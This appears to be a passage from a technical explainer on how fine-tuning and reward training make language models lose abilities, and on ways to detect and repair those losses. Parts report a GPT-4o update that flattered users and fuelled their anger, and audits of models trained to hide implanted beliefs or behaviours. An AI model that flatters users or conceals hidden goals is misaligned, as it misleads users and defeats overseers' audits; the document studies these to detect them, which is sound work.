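| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
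| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting "low" below 10%, "moderate" from 10% to 20% and "high" above that, and describe most of the forgetting they found as low to moderate. A model could therefore lose one question in 11 and still be labeled low. Larger models generally lost less. In one family trained on a small set of reasoning examples, losses fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. With large amounts of data, no single factor explained the results, although models trained on a broad mixture tended to lose less than those trained only on code.

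The study groups reward training with SFT because the two gave similar patterns. Most of its reasoning models learned from example answers, but three had substantial reward training, and their results could hardly be more different. Each cell gives the percentage of questions lost, then gained:

| Subject | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.5 / 22.5 | 13.1 / 15.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
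| Logic | 2.8 / 11.8 | 16.8 / 8.4 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Science and technology | 2.2 / 13.8 | 17.1 / 7.2 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Liberal arts | 3.1 / 6.3 | 23.7 / 5.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Common sense | 3.2 / 8.9 | 26.0 / 6.0 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Language | 7.9 / 9.7 | 18.2 / 9.6 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Knowledge | 13.2 / 9.0 | 25.4 / 4.1 | 2.5 / 3.4 |
| Culture | 15.7 / 2.9 | 27.0 / 3.4 | 0.7 / 1.1 |

QwQ-32B improved on average, but it lost far more than it gained in the "culture" group. That group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the results don't show that the models lost cultural knowledge in general. The "knowledge" label is also loose, since that group includes a task on counting objects.

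The large losses in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came mainly from failures to follow the prompt, and the model sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues think INTELLECT-2 changed little because its extra training had hardly any effect, even on mathematics. Its results are therefore a useful check on the method, and they suggest that random flips contribute only about 1% to the losses of a strong model. The figures for the other two models compare them with pre-trained models, so they include the effects of every later stage of training, not only the reward-based stage.

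### Losses within the rewarded task

A model can also start failing questions it used to answer correctly on the task it is being rewarded for, while it learns to answer others. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* calls this "correct-set turnover". In its GRPO run with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, accuracy on the validation questions levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of lost questions climbed towards the roughly 190 mentioned earlier. The losses didn't show up in the accuracy because newly solved questions offset them.

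Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it solves every time, but training on other problems can still make it worse at that one. The reward can correct this only once the model starts to fail on the problem and the problem comes up again in training.

The researchers rechecked problems on which every sampled response had been correct, and found at least one wrong response in 269 of 1,275 checks, or 21%. Chance could account for this without any forgetting. If the model's probability of solving a problem stays at 97%, all eight responses will be correct in 78% of checks, and at least one will be wrong in the other 22%.

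A controlled comparison gives better evidence. Starting from one checkpoint, the researchers either brought a set of mastered problems back into training immediately or waited 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer they waited, the further the share of problems the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts fell below the share in the immediate-review run. Bad luck should affect both runs equally, so it can't easily explain a gap that grows with the delay. However, some of the gap could come from extra learning during the early review rather than from forgetting during the wait.

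A developer should therefore save the results for each question on the target task as well. If the target score rises from 60% to 70%, the model may have gained 10% of the questions and lost none, or gained 25% and lost 15%. In the second case, users whose requests resemble the lost questions would find the fine-tuned model worse than the original, despite its higher score.

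## Searching for changes nobody thought to test

A statistical test can show whether a score fell, but only on an evaluation that someone ran. OpenAI has described two cases in which reward training changed ChatGPT in ways that the company's planned evaluations missed. Both times, people noticed the change while using the model.

### Two changes that people noticed first

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the first case to November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked the team to check for those words too. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

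The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

To find the cause, the team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. A habit can spread this way because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt. OpenAI also describes a second route, in which responses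 containing the habit become examples for later supervised training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

In the second, more serious case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

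Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval during training would probably win it in the trial too.

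Both cases concern behaviour, and neither account shows that a model lost an ability, but they are still useful to someone looking for such losses. A single mention of a goblin looks harmless, so the evidence lay in how often the word appeared and under which settings. The GPT-4o case shows the value of a check that doesn't depend on the same signal as the reward. Lost abilities are harder for users to notice than an odd word. For example, someone who needs a translation into Swahili usually can't tell that the translations have got worse.

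### Comparing responses without a list of tests

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this kind of search. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups on similar subjects, and have both models answer every prompt with the same sampling settings.
2. Set aside some prompts from each group. Show GPT-5 about 20 responses from each model to the other prompts, and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
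3. Give a cheaper language model this description and one response to a prompt that GPT-5 hasn't seen, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the first model. Repeat this 80 to 400 times.
4. Keep the description if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions.
5. Ask GPT-5 to summarise the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

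The AUC measures how well the ratings separate the two models' responses. It is the chance that a random response from the first model gets a higher rating than a random response from the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The correction, called Benjamini–Hochberg, is less strict than Bonferroni's. It aims to keep false findings to 5% of the accepted ones on average. It compares the $i$-th smallest of $M$ p-values with a threshold of $0.05\,i/M$ and accepts every finding up to the last one that passes. With 135 descriptions, the threshold is 0.00037 for the smallest p-value and 0.037 for the hundredth smallest.

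The team first tested the method on differences they had created themselves. They compared a Gemini model with a copy instructed to play one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist, and used prompts about the other 35. In all four runs for every persona, at least one accepted description identified the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a correct description, but for a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights only 10% did, probably because the model rarely expressed that view. The test was fairly easy because the personas changed the responses so much that the average AUC was 0.94.

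Pope and colleagues then studied three real changes to Llama models. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs:

| Change to the model | Opinions and personality (135 groups) | Sentences to complete (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
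| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed on topic better and rejected harmful ideas more often. The edited model's text drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the ten edits had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to a question. The edited model also became more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", had shown almost no change.

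The Harry Potter case most resembles a lost ability. When asked to complete sentences about real people and religions, the altered model left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors. None of the accepted descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59.

Pope and colleagues take the zero in the table as evidence that their method doesn't invent differences. The result is encouraging, but the two models did differ, and a true test would compare two sets of responses from the same model. The row is more useful as a warning that results depend on the choice of prompts, because the same two models looked alike on 135 groups and different on ten of the other 50.

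None of these changes came from training the Llama model on a reward. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of a coding agent before and after RL. GPT-5 compared 30 pairs of transcripts, each pair from the same task, and rated the updated agent's work higher in 25. The updated agent explored more before choosing a solution. On 100 software repair tasks, 18 went from failure to success and one from success to failure. All of these tasks were programming, close to what the reward had trained, so the comparison doesn't show whether RL damaged other abilities.

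#### How to read an accepted description

An accepted description may be partly wrong, because it often combines several differences and only has to help the judge recognise the model. If one of those differences is that a model makes more factual errors, the next step is to grade both models' answers to new factual questions. The team limited responses to 112 tokens, and gave the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output at most 196 tokens of reasoning. Someone comparing reasoning models would need far longer limits to see mistakes late in a solution.

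#### Rare changes

Judging responses one at a time works best for common changes. Suppose that a change affects a share $s$ of the updated model's responses, and that the judge always recognises these but rates all the others at random. The AUC is then $0.5 + s/2$. Substituting this into the formula that Pope and colleagues give for planning, the number of judgments needed for an 80% chance of detection is about

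$$N \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{3\,(s/2)^2} \approx \frac{8.2}{s^2}$$

for a single description at the 5% level. A change in 20% of responses takes about 200 judgments, while a change in 5% takes about 3,300. Even the largest number in the study, 400, would often miss a change that affected fewer than 14% of responses. GPT-5 might also fail to propose it, because a change in 5% of responses would appear only once, on average, among the 20 it reads.

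Comparing the two models' answers to the same prompt side by side can be more sensitive. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model list the differences within each of 1,000 pairs of answers, grouped similar differences, and had a judge check the resulting descriptions on 500 new pairs. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, this revealed harmful advice that appeared in only 17 of the new pairs (3.4%). The judge attributed it to the fine-tuned model every time. If both models had been equally likely to give such advice, the chance of all 17 coming from the fine-tuned model would be about 1 in 130,000.

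### Looking at probabilities and internals

Model diffing is a general term for comparing two models to find differences that nobody specified in advance. Some methods go beyond the models' written responses and compare the probabilities they assign to each word or the activity inside their networks.

Kempf and colleagues compared their simple method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The autoencoder method passes both models' responses through a third model and looks for features that are active more often for one set than the other. The two methods were about equally accurate. The autoencoder method was better at identifying particular symbols and phrases, while the simple method gave broader descriptions. Only the simple method detected that the Qwen model's average response had shrunk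 from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods missed the intended change in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. The model never stated that assumption in its responses to the test prompts. But both found side effects of the training, including less detailed answers and occasional repetition, which matter more to someone worried about lost abilities.

#### Comparing probabilities

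Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, gave both models the same ordinary web text and compared their logits, or raw output scores. For each token $v$ after a piece of text $x$, the method computes

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{updated}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{starting}}(x)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit. It lists the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, then counts how often each token makes the list. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions in each, which gives 30,000 lists. A model fine-tuned on baking may favour "cake" even in texts about something else.

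In one test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The leading tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. When the test used Spanish or multilingual text instead, colour words appeared, which matched a belief about Spanish responses.

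Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the full list. An auditor without it would see words such as "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and still have to work out what had changed. The method also ranks only increases, so a developer looking for losses would also need to list the tokens whose logits fell most. Even then, a lower logit for a French word wouldn't by itself show that the model's French had got worse.

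#### Comparing internal features

A crosscoder learns one set of features that reconstructs the internal activity of both models. Each feature has one vector for each model, and the relative length of the two vectors shows which model uses it more, with 0.5 meaning equal use. Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook small changes because shared features often matter more for accurate reconstruction.

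Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training objective so that the crosscoder must also reconstruct the difference between the two models. They tested it on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts or harmful advice, and found relevant features in all ten, compared with six for an earlier crosscoder. A feature counted only if strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour. The result was weakest for a model that had acquired a liking for cats from training on number sequences. Altering its feature had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about preferences.

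Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model, a test that Pope and colleagues lacked. Every ratio for the features reserved for differences was between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of those features passed the behavioural check. Harmless updates could still produce more false leads than identical copies did, because most of them change a model at least a little.

Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them using different tools. With ordinary chat, one of the agent's ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with a tool that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which analyse the model's internals, helped little. The agent had only the altered model, whereas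 a developer who also has the starting model can rule out habits that were already there.

### Do these methods work after reward training?

Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct edits to a model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made a more relevant comparison in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained copies of the same models on the same mathematics data with either SFT or RL, then used ordinary crosscoders to compare each copy with the original. SFT produced many features that belonged almost entirely to one model, while RL produced few. Until near the end of RL training, the features that stood out most at one checkpoint were also mostly different from those at the next.

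There are therefore fewer new features to find after reward training, even when behaviour has changed a lot. Qwen3-4B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 20.1% to 50.5% after RL. If a gain this large can come with few new features, a loss might too.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind such gains, using questions that only the RL-trained model answered correctly. Switching off 50 features made Qwen3-4B fail 43.9% of these questions on CommonsenseQA. Because the RL-trained model started with a perfect score on these questions, any disturbance could only lower it, so switching off 50 random features would be a useful control. A developer could use the same approach to help explain losses, starting from questions that only the original model answered correctly.

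*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to reproduce reasoning models by adding vectors for particular kinds of reasoning to the original model's internal activity at suitable moments. On mathematics, this recovered an average of roughly 76% of the performance of four RL-trained models, but far less for models that had learned from another model's answers. Reward training may therefore mostly change when a model uses skills it already has. If losses arise in the same way, they should appear as responses in which the model no longer tries a suitable method.

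For now, the case for starting with the written responses is practical. They show what users will see, and the search needs no access to internals:

| Method | When to use it | Evidence from reward-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words, formats and response lengths | First, on every response | OpenAI traced the goblins this way |
| Having a language model describe differences, then checking them on new prompts | As the main search, with paired responses if rare changes matter | One small comparison of coding agents |
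| Diff Mining | To get a list of topics to investigate, if both models share a tokenizer and their logits are available | Little: the main tests used models with implanted topics or beliefs |
| Crosscoders | To investigate a suspected change that responses don't explain, if the weights are available | Ordinary ones found few new features, and the ten Delta-Crosscoder tests included no reward-trained model |

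Cost is another reason for this order. Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 to propose and check each description, or about $18 for all 200 prompt groups, excluding the cost of running the two models. Training a Delta-Crosscoder took about 200 million tokens of text.

### Choosing prompts and interpreting an empty result

Real requests are the best starting point because they reflect what people use the model for. Kempf and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Rare uses need extra prompts, since a random sample of 1,000 requests may contain only a handful in Swahili. Results should also be kept separate for each system prompt or personality, as the goblin case showed. Some prompts should have answers the judge can check, because a judge model that doesn't know the right dose of a drug may describe a wrong answer as "more concise".

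If the search finds nothing, the developer can conclude only that these prompts brought out no common difference that this judge could recognise. That conclusion is much weaker than passing an equivalence test for a particular ability. The prompts may have missed the affected ability, as the opinion prompts did in the Harry Potter case.

When the search finds no changes, two controls make that result more informative. The developer can compare two sets of responses from the starting model to see how many false findings the method produces. They can also plant a known fault, for example by replacing 5% of the starting model's correct answers with subtly wrong ones, and check whether the search finds it. If the search finds the fault in most trials but finds nothing in the updated model, a similar fault of that size is unlikely on those prompts.

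Reading a random sample gives a firmer limit on the error rate for one kind of task. If an expert compares 300 pairs of French summaries and finds no serious new errors, the rate of such errors is probably below 1%, since the 95% upper limit after zero cases in $n$ is about $3/n$. This limit applies only to French summaries like those in the sample and to errors the expert would recognise.

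## Preventing or repairing the losses, and what each remedy costs

A developer who has confirmed a loss can accept it, go back to an earlier checkpoint, train again with different settings, or repair the updated model. Accepting it is reasonable if users don't need the ability, or if the developer can keep the starting model running for the requests it handles better. Going back to a saved checkpoint needs no further training, but that checkpoint has usually learned less of the target task. Retraining requires another full run. A repair usually takes less compute than retraining, but it can cause losses of its own. For example, PPO-ptx restored InstructGPT's reading scores but lowered its truthfulness.

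### Plotting what a remedy gains and gives up

Almost anything that weakens the training will reduce forgetting, because a model that learns nothing forgets nothing. To judge a remedy fairly, a developer can plot each version of the model as a point, with its target score on the horizontal axis and its score on one non-target ability on the vertical axis. Here are invented scores for a model that got worse at French after reward training on mathematics:

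| Version | Mathematics (target) | French |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 70 |
| Updated model | 60 | 58 |
| Training stopped halfway | 52 | 63 |
| Strong KL penalty | 48 | 62 |
| Average of the starting and updated weights | 55 | 67 |

One version beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Here, stopping halfway beats the KL penalty, and the average beats both. No version beats the starting model, the average or the updated model, so these three form the Pareto frontier. Moving along the frontier raises one score and lowers the other, so the choice depends on what the developer needs. If the product needs at least 58 in mathematics, for example, the average isn't good enough, and the developer should look for a version between it and the updated model.

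Most remedies have a setting that controls their strength, such as $\beta$ for the KL penalty. A fair comparison requires trying several settings of each remedy, comparing the remedies at the same target score, and plotting each ability separately. Small gaps between points may be due to chance, so they need the same paired tests as any other difference.

### An early comparison of remedies

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) drew such plots in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* for OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first taught it to follow instructions, then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model trained on those picks.

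As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and at translating French into English. Its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The paper plots these changes without listing the scores. The team then tried several remedies:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalising the distance between the current weights and the starting ones
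- LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone
- distillation, here a penalty on differences between the two models' outputs
- averaging the weights of the starting and updated models

All of these methods reduced the losses, but they also reduced the reward. Weight averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly every other method. With PPO, it also did better than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, although the stronger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat.

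Lin and colleagues tested most of the remedies by training a fresh copy of the model on the best responses saved from a normal run. The penalties might behave differently in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses throughout training. The weight penalty was also crude because it treated all weights alike, unlike CPO, which protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.

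The team also tried replay, which mixes old training data into the new training. They had access to OpenLLaMA's pre-training text and added up to four times as much of it as they had alignment data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. The likely reason is that the sample was tiny. Four times 400 million tokens is only 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in pre-training, so some abilities may hardly have appeared in it. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million tokens.)

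### Averaging the weights

If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\theta$ for the updated ones, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the starting model) to 1 (the updated model). This takes no training, and the developer needs data only to test different values of $\alpha$.

A rough calculation shows why averaging can work. Suppose that French scores peak at the starting model, mathematics scores peak at the updated one, and both follow a parabola in between. If the updated model has weight $\alpha$ in the average, the averaged model has $\alpha^2$ of the full loss in French and $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the full gain in mathematics. At $\alpha = 0.5$, that is a quarter of the loss and three quarters of the gain, which gives the 55 in mathematics and 67 in French in the table above. At $\alpha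 = 0.7$, the model would score 58.2 in mathematics and 64.1 in French, enough to meet the requirement of 58.

Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simple classifier whose features are each unreliable. Two models for similar tasks may rely on partly different features, and their average can use both sets. If each model uses $n$ features and they share $n_o$ of them, averaging strengthens the signal by a factor of

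$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}$$

This is 1.41 if the models share no features, 1.15 if they share half, and 1 if they share all of them. Averaging does not help if the two tasks have no answers in common.

The team expected different tasks to have the most in common in a network's early layers, which handle basic features such as word meanings. When they averaged only the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the other scores improved. This fits the theory, though it covers a one-layer classifier, not a language model.

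This result led to a layer-wise version, heterogeneous model averaging, which divides the network into three parts and gives each its own $\alpha$. The three values must average to a chosen number, and within that limit the method picks the values that make about 2,000 high-scoring responses from the updated model most probable. It needs no data for the abilities at risk.

In Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained on pairs of better and worse responses, the layer-wise version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and the paper's table doesn't include the model from before preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the original loss was recovered.

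Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the update, which would very likely lower the reward. In some experiments, they may have used $\alpha$ for the weight of the starting model instead. A developer should therefore test the whole range of $\alpha$ rather than copy 0.2.

#### Later results are less encouraging

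Averaging is one form of model merging, which combines the weights of several related models. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey, describes merging with the original model as a common way to recover general skills, though researchers have studied this use less systematically than others. Harmon and colleagues tried merging in their large study of forgetting and concluded that it "does not yet reliably mitigate forgetting". *CapTrack* (2026) tested several merging methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after supervised training on legal text, and found that none preserved general abilities without limiting what the model learned about law.

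The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that longer fine-tuning made models harder to merge. More than half of the training examples that models got wrong only after merging were among the hardest 30%. An averaged model could therefore do well on an easy benchmark and still fail on hard examples. Averaging takes little enough compute to try first, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that it will work.

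### Replaying old prompts with new responses

Replay can also use old prompts without the old responses. Luo, Zhang and colleagues call this Continual Prompt Replay in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026). They trained models with GRPO on one reasoning task after another, replacing up to half of the 512 prompts in each batch with prompts from earlier tasks. The current model wrote five new responses to every prompt, and a program scored them as usual.

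They tested two sequences of text tasks with Qwen3-4B and three sequences of visual puzzles with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the average percentage correct over all the tasks in a sequence:

| Sequence | Before training | One task at a time | With prompt replay | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 17.5 | 49.9 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Algebra | 43.2 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Counting patterns in pictures | 24.8 | 25.5 | 37.2 | 30.9 |
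| Solid shapes | 24.1 | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.6 |
| Position and movement | 28.7 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 35.3 |

The text results are more convincing than the picture results. The picture questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and each sequence has only about 150 to 280 test questions.

The responses had to be new for replay to help. When the team replayed responses from an earlier version of the model on the algorithms sequence, the final average was 47.5%, lower than with no replay. Replay with new responses lengthened a run on eight GPUs only from 14.6 to 14.8 hours, because the replayed prompts took the place of other prompts.

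Replay raised the final average over the five sequences by 6.4 points, but it did not reduce forgetting. Better learning of each task during its own training added 4.9 points, and more help from earlier tasks to later ones added 2.4. Changes after a task's own training subtracted 0.9, so forgetting was slightly worse. A KL penalty towards the previous model instead improved retention by 5.4 points but reduced learning by 5.0.

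Replay did not reduce target performance on average, even though up to half of each batch went to old tasks. That may be because the tasks were all reasoning puzzles, so training on one helped with the others. In the algorithms sequence, 82% of the pairs of tasks pushed the weights in broadly similar directions. Replaying translation prompts during mathematics training could lower mathematics performance.

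The method also needs an automatic check for every ability it replays, which rules out tact and most kinds of writing. It replays only prompts on which the model's latest success rate was between 24% and 70%, which with five responses means two or three correct. If the model solved a problem five times out of five last time, the method never replays it and so can't detect whether the model later forgets how to solve it. A developer who wants to prevent forgetting should also replay a random sample of mastered problems.

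### Choosing preference data that does less harm

A developer can also change the training data before the run. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and needs neither a reward model nor new samples from the model. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score with three parts:

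- **Probability gap.** The starting model finds one response much more probable per token than the other. Either it already has the right preference and has little to learn, or training must overturn a strong preference.
- **Length gap.** One response is much longer, so the update may mostly teach the model about length.
- **Shared vocabulary.** The prompt and preferred response use many of the same words as general benchmarks, which the team expected to make learning the preference harder.

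To check these ideas, the team divided the pairs into fifths by each part of the score and trained a Llama model on each fifth. Training on the fifth with the smallest probability gaps reduced general ability by 0.1 points, and training on the fifth with the largest reduced it by 3.5. For length, the reductions were 0.4 and 2.2 points. Shared vocabulary had no clear effect on forgetting, but the model learned less about people's preferences from pairs with more of it.

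BALIGN trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. Each cell below gives the average loss on five general benchmarks, followed by the gain in alignment, both in points:

| Training pairs | Llama 8B, helpfulness | Llama 8B, harmlessness | Qwen 7B, helpfulness | Qwen 7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5.4 / 3.8 | 5.4 / 8.7 | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.5 / 8.1 |
| A random 5% | 2.1 / 3.2 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 3.5 |
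| BALIGN's 5% | 0.9 / 4.6 | 0.9 / 10.8 | 0.4 / 3.4 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

Even training on a random 5% of the data avoided between half and four fifths of the loss, probably because training was so much shorter. The full helpfulness data takes about 1,030 updates, and 5% of it takes about 51. BALIGN's main advantage over random selection was that it kept or improved the alignment gain.

That gain measures how often the model gives the preferred response in a test pair a higher probability than the rejected one, not whether people would prefer what the model writes itself. The method needs preference pairs and sample text covering the abilities to be protected. Kim and colleagues tuned it with data from the same benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. The study is also only indirect evidence about PPO or GRPO, which train on the model's own responses.

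### Distilling from an earlier checkpoint

The starting model still has the lost ability, so it can act as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the updated model (the student) writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account from October 2025, gives each token $y_t$ the advantage

$$A_t = \log\frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

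Here $p_t$ is the probability that the student gave to the token, and $q_t$ is the probability that the teacher gives it after the same text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is +1.61 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave a token 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.69 and training makes it less likely. On average, these updates reduce KL(student ‖ teacher). When the teacher is the starting model, the method works like the usual KL penalty, except that the developer can apply it to prompts outside the target task.

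Thinking Machines tried this on Qwen3-8B after supervised training on the company's internal documents. That training taught the model about the company but made it worse at following instructions. To limit the damage, the team mixed in general chat prompts with responses from the original Qwen3-8B. They then distilled from the original model on chat prompts. Yiran gives the results in notes on the experiment:

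| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat data prevented most of the loss but lowered the target-task score by 7 points. Distillation then recovered 4 of the 6 points still lost on IFEval, and the target score rose too. However, supervised training caused the damage, and the table covers only one non-target ability.

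The method needs the teacher's weights or token probabilities and a set of prompts, but no correct answers or checking program. It can take much less computing than reinforcement learning (RL) because the teacher gives feedback on every token. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team showing that on-policy distillation reached a higher mathematics score than RL in about a tenth of the computing time. That comparison tested teaching a model new skills, not repairing old ones. Developers already use the technique on a large scale. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers.

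The teacher can only score what the student writes, so it cannot reinforce a method the student no longer uses. Thinking Machines notes that supervised training can introduce new behaviour, which distillation can then strengthen. A developer could therefore start with a short round of SFT on the starting model's answers. The distillation should leave out the target task's own prompts, because training on them would pull the student back towards the starting model's weaker answers.

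#### When the loss is within the target task

If the model can no longer answer some questions within the target task, the best teachers may be earlier checkpoints from the same run. Bian and colleagues regularly switched the teacher to the checkpoint that solved most of the problems the student was getting wrong. They distilled only on the student's failed attempts at problems where that teacher did better.

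The most accurate checkpoint was less useful than an earlier one. The checkpoint from step 490 answered 54.9% of the validation questions correctly and solved 57 that the student missed, while the one from step 250 answered 52.75% correctly but solved 78 that the student missed.

They also compared distillation with merging the checkpoints, using a 3-billion-parameter search agent:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
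|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| Equal average of checkpoints | 42.5% | 35.1% |
| Best merging method without training | 43.7% | 36.2% |
| Distillation on all problems and attempts | 42.7% | 35.3% |
| Distillation with the restrictions | 45.4% | 37.9% |

Most of the improvement depended on restricting what the student learned from each teacher. The repaired 3-billion-parameter model still did worse than GRPO on one of seven question-answering tests. The experiments tested agent tasks, so they don't show how the repair affected abilities such as translation.

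### Keeping some tests back

A developer who uses the same tests to choose a repair and to judge it will probably overrate it, partly because luck helps decide which repair scores highest. If 20 repaired models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the top scorer will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average.

A repair can also restore the tested abilities and leave the rest damaged. Lin and colleagues showed this with AdaMerging, an existing method that tunes a separate averaging ratio for each layer. When they tuned the ratios on reading comprehension, the merged model did poorly on common-sense questions. Their own method had a milder form of the problem. Dividing the network into nine parts instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension.

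Each remedy can mislead in its own way:

| Remedy | How it can look better than it is |
|---|---|
| Stopping early | The chosen checkpoint comes before the tested abilities decline but after others have |
| Weight averaging | The ratio suits the tested abilities, or the tests are too easy to show what merging lost |
| Prompt replay | The model practises the same kinds of question that the tests ask |
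| Preference data selection | The filter removes pairs that harm the benchmarks used to tune it, but keeps pairs that harm other abilities |
| On-policy distillation | The old behaviour returns only on prompts like those used for distillation |

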